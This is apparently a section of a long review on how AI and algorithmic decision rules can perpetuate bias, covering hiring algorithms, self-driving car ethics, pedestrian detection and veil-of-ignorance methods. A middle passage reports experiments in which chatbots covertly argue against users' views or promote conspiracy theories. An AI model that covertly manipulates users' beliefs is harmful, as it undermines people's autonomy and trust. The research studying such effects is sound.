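A fixed rule can therefore prolong discrimination without changing anyone's views. Researchers in 2026 were still scoring language models against Moral Machine answers from 2016 and 2017, and a developer who trained a model to improve that score would train it on opinions almost ten years old. But in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names in 2023, while none of the later models showed a significant preference for them. The risk seems greater for rules that nobody has to revisit. Fixing a rule can also preserve a weaker bias. Explicit bias against fat people rose by 11% between 2021 and 2024, so a rule that copied the attitudes of 2021 would now be less biased than the public.

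*Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research in which discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between employers. An applicant whom one firm rejects out of prejudice can therefore try another, but this doesn't help if both firms use the same screening program. If ten firms each reject half their applicants independently, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by every firm, compared with half if all ten use an identical program.

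Real hiring falls between these extremes. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. About 26% of applications from Black people went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US legal standards. Using different language models may not solve the problem, since *Monocultural Biases* cites an experiment in which several models all rejected some of the same people.

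For an individual, this can make a bias last. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly marked him down for a mental health condition. But these studies do not follow the bias over time, so they cannot show that it lasts longer in society as a whole. A shared program could even end the bias sooner, because one correction by the vendor would reach every employer that uses it.

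### Whether advice changes people's views

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested this on the trolley problem three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The chatbot sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and a dilemma about either switching the trolley to another track or pushing a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley, then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

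The advice shifted judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. The analysis includes only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect on less attentive readers could be smaller. Participants gave their judgements immediately, so the study does not show whether the effect lasted.

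Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether the chatbot has to give reasons to influence people's judgements. A follow-up by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that it does not. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), advice with reasons changed people's private judgements, while recommendations without reasons had little effect.

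Two experiments checked whether such changes last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from total well-being. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.98 standard deviations in how much weight they gave to well-being, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.73. The difference in their commitment to moral rules shrank more, from 0.90 to 0.53.

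Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Average high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 about two weeks later, while low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The later changes were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were inconsistent.

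These experiments show that a chatbot instructed to change people's moral views can change them for at least two weeks. None tested whether a chatbot that favours executives makes its users favour them too.

### From biased people to a biased machine and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a bias from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

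A new set of participants then gave their own answer for each group of faces before seeing the program's. They answered "more sad" 50% of the time at the start, 56% on average while working with the program, and 61% in the last block of trials, which was about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the program's bias. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

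Inconsistent human answers caused much of the amplification. When the researchers trained the program on correct labels with a 3% bias added, it reproduced the 3%. When they added the same bias to random labels, it answered "more sad" every time. People's answers to moral dilemmas are also inconsistent, so a program trained on them could amplify bias too. But judging faces has a correct answer, and people may give up a guess about sadness more easily than a view about whose life matters. The loop can also improve people's judgements, as it did when they worked with an accurate program.

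### What happens in ordinary use

Most persuasion experiments tell people to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let 3,160 people use a general-purpose chatbot for whatever they wanted. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

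After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with no clear build-up in the weekly surveys. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, as the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic conversations. But in a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

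In the toy model, λ is probably tiny for subjects that people rarely raise with a chatbot, such as which pedestrian a car should hit. Stereotypes about gender and jobs could come up much more often, in cover letters, stories and career advice, so the result for basic income may not apply to them.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbot conversations designed to weaken people's confidence in their political opinions did so for up to 21 days, but those designed to strengthen it had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots entrench existing views by making people more certain of them, although a chatbot could still prolong a bias by passing it on to people who did not have it.

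Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models could increase belief in conspiracy theories, but that later corrective conversations reversed the effect. A preference for executives may be harder to correct, because it need not rest on a false belief.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models and their users could reinforce each other's beliefs until alternatives disappear. In its mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on their own earlier belief, and so becomes more confident.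 The AI then learns from these more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, a the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and h the weight each person gives the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1) × a × h > 1

the group has no chance of settling on the true value, however much evidence its members collect. At or below 1, beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold if both weights are above 0.1.

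Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but concede that it may not hold for very large groups, because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. Similarly, an AI's training should give each user less weight as the number of users grows. If a shrinks in inverse proportion to that number, adding users no longer makes lock-in more likely. The theorem also concerns estimates of a quantity with a true value, so it could apply to a false stereotype about who commits crime, but not to a preference about whom to save, which is not an estimate.

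The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their own opinions on four controversial topics. Opinions on all four converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

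For real-world evidence, the team used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Diversity also turned downwards when new versions arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

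Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks what people write about, not what they believe, so someone who starts asking about fewer moral topics has not necessarily become more prejudiced or more certain of an existing prejudice.

### Training on a model's own output

A model can also pass a bias on to its successors without changing anybody's mind. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on human-written professional biographies. They had it write new ones, trained it further on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. Their main bias measure compares how reliably the model identifies the occupations of men and women from their biographies.

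When the model continued the openings of human biographies, this gap grew from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round and was 19.4 after the fifth. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and later fell to 13.5. A broader measure of social bias roughly doubled with the first method and rose by about 40% with the second. Bias can grow before the usual checks reveal a problem. After one round of the first method, the gap had already widened, but the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

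This was a severe test, with a very small model and little fresh human text. Proskurina and colleagues cite research showing that keeping enough human data in the mix can prevent or reduce the loss of quality that repeated training on synthetic text causes. Human data should also limit how long a bias lasts. Suppose that in the toy model, each new version of the rule takes 90% of its bias from the previous version and 10% from the public:

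r(t+1) = 0.9r(t) + 0.1b(t)

With δ and λ still at 0.05 and both b and r starting at 0.4, the bias still fades to zero, but the rule entrenches it by slowing the fading from 5% per period to about 3%. The bias takes 19 periods to halve instead of 14.

### Why a machine's bias may be easier to correct

A bias copied into an algorithm might end sooner than it otherwise would, because discrimination is easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that a manager accused of rejecting women can lie, or may sincerely not know what influenced the decision. An investigator cannot rerun the manager's decision with only the applicant's gender changed, but can easily do so with an algorithm. The investigator can also examine the data the algorithm learned from and the goal its designers chose, then work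 out which of them produced a gap between groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues add that an algorithm has no wish to discriminate and no ulterior motive to hide. Implicit bias has the most influence when people decide without structure, and a well-designed algorithm removes that opportunity. They cite an analysis of decisions in New York about whom to jail before trial, which found that an algorithm could in principle reduce the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates, so they would benefit most.

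Americans' implicit age bias was about the same in 2024 as in 2007, so leaving decisions to people does not guarantee that a bias will fade. An engineer who found a weight on social status in a car's decision rule could set it to zero for the whole fleet, which no training course could do for a population of drivers. Because hiring algorithms are software, Bommasani and Bana could also rerun them to find out how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied for.

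But these benefits depend on keeping records of the algorithm and having access to them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the law should require organisations to store an algorithm's components, including its training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect than it is now. Someone must also have the authority and a reason to act on the results, because a vendor that finds a bias can leave it in place.

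The rule must also be simple enough to correct. Developers can delete a weight from a car's formula or change a kidney patient's score, but a language model has no single setting that controls how it treats homeless people. Instructions meant to counter its bias can backfire, and a model can pass a bias test based on names while still discriminating by dialect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also mainly discuss decisions with an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a defendant returns to court. If an algorithm underestimates one group, the outcomes can reveal the mistake. A rule trained on trolley-style dilemmas has no such outcome, because it is meant to match human preferences. An auditor could show that the rule favours executives, but the developer could reply that this is what it was designed to do. Before anyone could correct the rule, someone would have to decide that social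 status should not count.

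## Which personal features a rule may use

Germany has decided that a self-driving car should not consider personal features when it cannot avoid harming someone. The ban is easy to state, but it treats all personal features alike, and a car can comply with it and still put some groups at greater risk.

### The German ban

The ban began as rule 9 of the 20 rules that Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up for the transport minister. When an accident is unavoidable, rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but the people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

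In *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, an interviewer asked commission member Christoph Lütge what a car should do if it had to hit either a child or an older person. Lütge replied that the car should not decide by age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable.

The commission's members did not fully agree on whether a car may take the number of casualties into account. They accepted a ruling by Germany's constitutional court, in a case about hijacked aircraft, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But they also reasoned that programming a car in advance to minimise casualties could be in everyone's interest, as long as it lowers everyone's risk equally, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people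 whom nobody can identify in advance. This reasoning does not support a rule that favours executives, because such a rule protects them by raising the risk to others, and a homeless person knows beforehand which group they are in.

Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law made only part of rule 9 binding. As Kirchmair (2023) explains in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm and to give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it also did not require cars to save the larger group. Kirchmair considers these omissions a reason not to treat the law as a model for other countries.

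The law is broader than rule 9 in one respect: it refers to personal characteristics without listing any, so it plausibly covers social status, which the commission's list does not mention. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's. The decree was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would put their occupants first, and it removes one way wealthy people could buy protection.

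The ban was still in force in 2026. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the Road Traffic Act published by Germany's justice ministry, kept the same wording after an amendment on 12 May that year. It also allows cars approved under a 2022 European Union regulation, which contains a similar ban.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) note in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that a European Commission expert group took a different approach in 2020, treating dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk. This shifts attention from whom a car should kill to how much risk it should impose on each person in ordinary traffic. The group also recommended redressing inequalities in vulnerability among road users, so a car may have to take more care around a cyclist than around a lorry. Although this distinguishes between kinds of road user, it shows that fair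 treatment can require treating people differently.

### Whether age may count

A ban on all personal features treats a preference for children the same as a preference for executives. Survey respondents distinguished between the two. Most wanted cars to ignore gender and status, but respondents were divided over whether cars should consider age. Philosophers and health economists are also divided over the use of age.

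One argument for favouring the young is that a rule should save as many years of life as possible. A child will probably live for another 70 years and an 80-year-old for another eight or nine, so saving the child does more good. The fair-innings argument, which the health economist Alan Williams developed in the 1990s, is based instead on the years people have already had. Its premise is that everyone has a claim to roughly a normal lifespan. Someone who dies at 20 misses most of the lifespan that someone who dies at 85 has already had.

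In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris, who later criticised the Moral Machine, offered a reason to ignore age. Everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the rest of their life. Nobody knows how long that will be, and an old person can value it as much as a young one. On this view, people have an equal interest in continuing to live, so a rule that favours the young wrongs the old.

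These arguments often conflict, even about which of two people has the stronger claim. The table uses a simple version of fair innings, in which everyone under 70 has an equal claim and comes before everyone over 70.

| Choice between | Most life-years | Fair innings | Equal interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child of 10 and a person of 80 | The child | The child | Neither |
| Healthy people of 30 and 40 | The 30-year-old | Neither | Neither |
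| Healthy people of 75 and 85 | The 75-year-old | Neither | Neither |
| A 30-year-old with five years to live and a healthy 75-year-old | The 75-year-old | The 30-year-old | Neither |

Counting life-years can also bring in other kinds of discrimination. On average, women live longer than men and rich people live longer than poor people. Among people of the same age, a rule that estimated remaining years as accurately as possible would favour women over men and the rich over the poor, even if it used gender and wealth only to predict lifespan.

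Taken strictly, the equal-interest argument gives someone with a week to live the same claim as someone with 50 years left, which few people would accept if only one of them could be saved. The argument is more persuasive when both people have a good part of their lives ahead of them.

Age also differs from gender and race because most people are both young and old at some point. A permanent rule that favoured the young would protect everyone in childhood and disadvantage them in old age, so it could treat people equally over a whole lifetime. This is a reason to regard it as less unjust than a rule favouring men or white people. But people who are already old when the rule begins would be disadvantaged without ever having benefited.

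A modest preference for children over very old people is not clearly unjust, but a car would apply it unreliably. Its sensors cannot detect a diagnosis or a date of birth, and it might mistake a short adult for a child. A weight learned from Moral Machine choices doesn't help, because players never said which argument they had in mind. A ban on using age is defensible for these practical reasons, even if some preferences about age are fair.

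### Benefit and worth

Fitness can be a good reason to choose one patient over another. If only one intensive-care bed is free, and one patient would probably recover with treatment while the other would die even with it, doctors can give the bed to the first because of what the treatment can achieve, without judging that patient's life to be worth more. They do judge one life to be worth less if they expect both patients to survive with treatment but pass over one because they think life with a disability is less worth saving.

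These judgements are easy to confuse. In March 2020, England's health guidance body, NICE, advised hospitals to use a frailty scale when deciding which Covid patients should receive intensive care. Within days, after objections on behalf of disabled people, it clarified that the scale was unsuitable for people with learning disabilities, autism or stable long-term disabilities. A person who needs help with washing and dressing can score as frail and still have a good chance of surviving.

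The medical argument does not justify the preference for fit people in the Moral Machine experiment. An athlete and a large man both survive if the car misses them, so fitness does not increase the benefit of being spared. If anything, a frail person benefits more, because a collision would do them more harm.

Social status is even harder to defend, and people have used it to allocate treatment without any algorithm. In the early 1960s, a centre in Seattle could treat only a few patients with long-term dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Doctors first removed the medically unsuitable candidates. A committee of seven then chose among the rest, knowing that those it turned down would probably die. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

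The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in 1962 that the committee considered candidates' age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation, emotional stability, past performance and future potential. In a 1968 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused such committees of judging people by middle-class values. They wrote that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have had poor prospects in the Pacific Northwest if he had bad kidneys.

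The committee's questions about income and church or community work put people who had already had fewer opportunities at a disadvantage in competing for treatment. Its defenders could say that it had to choose somehow, and that a parent's death harms the children too, but a lottery among medically suitable candidates would have avoided this disadvantage.

A narrower argument for considering someone's job is that treating them first may help save others. In an epidemic, for example, a nurse who is treated first may be able to treat other patients. This argument depends on what the person will do in that emergency, so it applies equally to a hospital cleaner without whom the ward could not open. It doesn't support a general preference for executives, and it gives little support for favoring doctors in car crashes, where a pedestrian's profession will rarely help save anyone else.

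Seattle also shows that the alternative to an algorithm may be a group of people who discriminate in private. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. The supply of treatment grew, and committees no longer had to ration dialysis by social worth.

### What a ban on features misses

Deleting a forbidden feature from the data may not enforce a ban on it, because correlated features can take its place. For example, an engineer can delete "executive" from the list of characters in the Moral Machine model. If the data still records clothing, the fitting procedure will put extra weight on suits, because suits help to predict which pedestrian players chose to save. The new rule would then favour people in suits, even though it has no weight for social status.

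Engineers cannot delete age from some cars' driving systems, because it is not a separate input. As Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *VLM-VPI*, end-to-end driving systems turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. A camera image contains plenty of information about a pedestrian's age, so a regulator would have to test how such a car behaves towards different pedestrians.

A car can also distinguish between people because it is trying to reduce injuries. Suppose it can brake and steer left, with a 20% chance of hitting a frail older pedestrian, or steer right, with a 35% chance of hitting a sturdy younger one. If hit, the older person has a 60% chance of serious injury and the younger person a 30% chance. The table compares three versions of the car's software. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

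| What the car minimises | Steering left, towards the older person | Steering right, towards the younger person | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries, taking frailty into account | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120 | 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 | Right |
| Serious injuries, assuming a 45% chance for everyone | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.090 | 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.158 | Left |
| Serious injuries weighted by years left (10 and 50) | 0.120 × 10 = 1.2 | 0.105 × 50 = 5.25 | Left |

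In 100 such cases, the version that considers frailty would cause about 10.5 serious injuries, all to younger people. The version that ignores it would cause 12, all to older people, whom collisions hurt most. But to consider frailty, the car would have to estimate it from something like posture or walking speed, which are proxies for age.

German law does not make clear which version it requires. The law requires manufacturers to reduce harm, which favours the first. It also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, and rule 9 lists physical constitution as one of them, which favours the second. A manufacturer could argue that the first version gives everyone's injuries the same weight and uses frailty only to predict them. That distinction seems reasonable, but it might not convince a young pedestrian hit by the car because an older one looked fragile. The third version is much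 harder to reconcile with the ban, because it values the same injury five times as highly in a younger person.

A ban on recording personal features can also make discrimination harder to find. Pu and colleagues note that several major driving datasets have no age labels. A car may be worse at avoiding children than adults even if nothing in its software mentions children, and an engineer who has only these datasets cannot tell whether it is.

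### Sharing out risk

Geisslinger and colleagues specify a rule directly instead of learning one from public choices. Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk that each path imposes on each road user. It sorts the paths into categories by whether they meet basic requirements, including a maximum acceptable risk. It then gives each path in the best available category a penalty score and follows the path with the lowest score. The car repeats this process at every time step, so the same method covers emergencies and ordinary overtaking.

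Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much the collision would change a road user's speed:

Δv of A = [mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B)] × relative speed of A and B

It estimates harm from this using a formula fitted to American crash records. The formula also includes the area of impact and whether a vehicle protects the road user. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life.

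Without those features, a rule's harm predictions can still vary with wealth, because they depend on vehicle mass. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 1,000 kg car, the struck car's speed changes by 64% of the two cars' relative speed. If it hits a 2,500 kg car instead, the figure is 42%. The model therefore predicts more harm to the people in the smaller car. Small cars tend to be cheaper, so a planner that considered only harm to others would often steer towards the richer household's car. A pedestrian's body size matters much less, because almost any pedestrian is very light compared with a car.

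The part of the path's cost that concerns risk combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × worst possible harm − w₁ × responsibility discount

The first term favours the lowest total risk. The second averages the differences in risk between pairs of road users, so that the car does not lower the total by putting most of it on one person. The third protects whoever could suffer the greatest harm, however unlikely that harm is. The last gives less weight, but never zero, to people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke traffic rules.

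The weights determine how much extra average risk the car accepts to make the risks more equal. Suppose one path exposes the passenger to a risk of 0.1% and a cyclist to 0.9%, while another exposes both to 0.6%. The first path has the lower average, at 0.5%, but the two people's risks differ by 0.8 percentage points. If average risk and inequality have equal weight, and the other terms are ignored, the paths score 1.3 and 0.6, and the car takes the second because its score is lower. If inequality has a tenth of the weight, the scores are 0.58 and 0.60, and the car takes the first.

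Somebody still has to choose these weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a United Nations requirement that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", but it does not specify how much risk is tolerable or who should bear it. They say the planner could be adjusted to different cultures or even individuals, but that further research must establish how far this is permissible. Survey answers could therefore still influence the planner through the weights. They could shift risk between passengers and cyclists, but could not create a preference for executives, because the planner has no information about status.

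The responsibility discount could still disadvantage young children, who are more likely than adults to run into the road without looking. A planner that gives less weight to anyone who breaks a traffic rule would discount them more often than adults, even though age is not an input. The designers say the size of the discount needs further study. Exempting anyone who might be a child would require the car to estimate age.

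So far, the evidence for the planner comes from simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues analysed its principles in 2,000 scenarios. One of them works at the IEAI in Munich, whose *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* reports that cyclists faced higher risks with a selfish planner than with this one. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road with a research vehicle.

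Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver does not know this and could react badly. They simulated 683 scenarios with planners that also estimated how predictable the car would seem to others. A planner that balanced everybody's risk raised the risk to the car by about 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's own risk. A planner that considered only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put the car in so much danger. The other simulated vehicles did not react to the car, so the figures may not hold in real traffic.

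### Whom the car fails to detect

A planner can protect a pedestrian only if the car has detected them. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading detection programs performed clearly worse on children. In a larger test, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight programs on 8,311 street images from four datasets and had people label the pedestrians' apparent age and gender. One dataset also had labels for skin tone. The table shows the average share of pedestrians whom the programs missed.

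| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

All eight programs missed children significantly more often than adults. Even Faster RCNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, five times the rate. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 61.3% of children and 44.7% of adults, a much smaller ratio. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this gap, because the images contained 19,524 adults and 591 children.

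Li and colleagues suggest that the main cause is size. Children take up less of the image, and the people the programs missed also tended to appear small. This bias can arise without anyone valuing children less, and it runs against the Moral Machine players' strong preference for the young. A car could be programmed to protect children above everyone else and still hit more of them because it failed to detect them in time.

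The evidence on skin colour is less consistent. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, and three of the four general-purpose programs missed light-skinned people significantly more often. But *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which detection was 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in poor light. The claim that detectors fail dark-skinned pedestrians in general is therefore too strong, but a particular car should be tested before anyone assumes it works equally well for everyone.

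Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The programs were worse at detecting people seen from the side, as those crossing in front of a car usually are, and people whose legs were close together, as when standing still. The program with the lowest overall miss rate had the smallest gaps.

These figures are good evidence of a weakness that manufacturers should test for, but they do not measure its size in current vehicles or how often a commercial self-driving car would hit someone. The programs are published research models, some of them several years old, and they were tested on single images. A real car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many successive images, and the car usually has radar or laser sensors as well.

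Detection also involves a value judgement about how bad different mistakes are. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that programs usually choose the most probable label, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a program calculates that part of an image is 60% likely to be road and 40% likely to be a person, it will choose "road". But if mistaking a person for road counts as twice as bad as the opposite mistake, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "road" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "person", so the program chooses "person".

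Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 proposals from the public for how heavily to penalize such mistakes. The proposals differed between men and women, and between people who imagined themselves as passengers and people who imagined themselves outside the car. These differences affected how reliably a program would detect pedestrians close to the car. Public preferences could therefore change who is at risk before any planner compares two paths. A heavier penalty for missing any person would probably help children most, since programs are less certain about small figures, and the car would not need to identify anyone as a child. The car would also brake more often for objects that are not people.

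Pu and colleagues took the opposite approach and used age to protect people. Their system estimates whether a pedestrian is a child, an adult or a senior, then multiplies the braking margin by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for seniors. They compared it in simulation with a version that used one margin for everybody, on 60 scenarios per age group. Near misses, in which the car and the pedestrian came within two seconds of colliding, fell from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for seniors, and stayed at 2 for adults.

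This use of age does not seem to break the German ban, which applies when a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Braking earlier for a child can prevent that situation, and in these tests it made the three groups' safety more equal without making adults less safe. But the system depends on recognising age correctly, and on real street images it correctly predicted whether children would give way in only six of eight cases. A manufacturer could avoid guessing ages by giving everyone the same margin as a child, but journeys would be slower.

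## Correcting preferences before they are used

Several researchers would correct people's preferences before anyone builds a rule from them, rather than ban the rule from using personal features. They would either ask people in a way that keeps prejudice out or discard answers that break a principle.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Rawls thought they would follow maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone, and would pick the option with the best average outcome. Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by maximin, because a person who always avoided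 the worst possible outcome would never cross a road.

Derek Leben turned maximin into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If manoeuvres tie, the car compares their next-lowest chances, and so on. If all the chances tie, it chooses at random.

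Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. The last column of its table adds up everyone's chances.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, but hit the pedestrians | 99% | 5% | 5% | 1.19 |
| Swerve into a wall | 1% | 99% | 1% | 3.97 |

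Under maximin, the car should brake and hit the pedestrians, because the worst-off person then has a 5% chance of survival rather than 1%, even though nearly three more people can be expected to die. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being any of the five people, would want the car to swerve, because the chooser's chance of survival is 79% if it swerves and 24% if it brakes. Maximin is also very sensitive to small errors. If the pedestrians' chance were 1% and the passenger's 5%, the car would swerve, and no car can estimate survival that precisely.

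Leben replies that any rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who really did not know who they would be might accept this one. *Ethics for Robots* argues more generally that engineers should work out how self-interested beings can cooperate, rather than simulate the moral psychology that evolved to help them do so. A car built this way would not learn people's prejudices, because it would not learn from their choices.

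### What people choose behind the veil

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with over 6,000 participants, on whether the veil changes people's answers. In one, participants imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being a car's passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and were more likely than people who had done the exercise with the odds reversed to approve of a car that sacrifices its passenger. Both exercises involved the same amount of arithmetic, so the effect seems to come from giving participants equal odds of being each person.

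In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) compared maximin, which maximizes the lowest individual chance of survival, with maximizing the sum of everyone's chances. They gave 239 Italians a dilemma involving one passenger and three pedestrians, and told them they were equally likely to be any of the four. Participants first saw only the chances of survival, then saw which person each chance belonged to.

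| Manoeuvre | Chances of passenger and three pedestrians | Chose it without roles | Chose it with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 64% | 52% |
| Highest minimum | 42%, 38%, 38%, 90% | 33% | 42% |
| Protects the passenger | 99%, 1%, 1%, 99% | 4% | 6% |

The researchers expected maximin to do best when people knew least, but found the opposite. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, which may have affected the result. Once participants learned their roles, 72% of those cast as pedestrians chose the highest total, which saved the pedestrians, compared with 28% of those cast as the passenger.

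Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, got a result closer to Rawls's prediction. Their 2,508 participants played a game in which an AI assistant helped a group harvest trees. Each participant decided whether the assistant should help the worst-placed players or maximise the total harvest. In four of five studies, people who did not know their own position had 2.2 to 9.3 times the odds of choosing to help the worst-placed, compared with people who did know. In the second study, 66% of them made the same choice again after moving to a position where it would cost them money, compared with 30% of the others.

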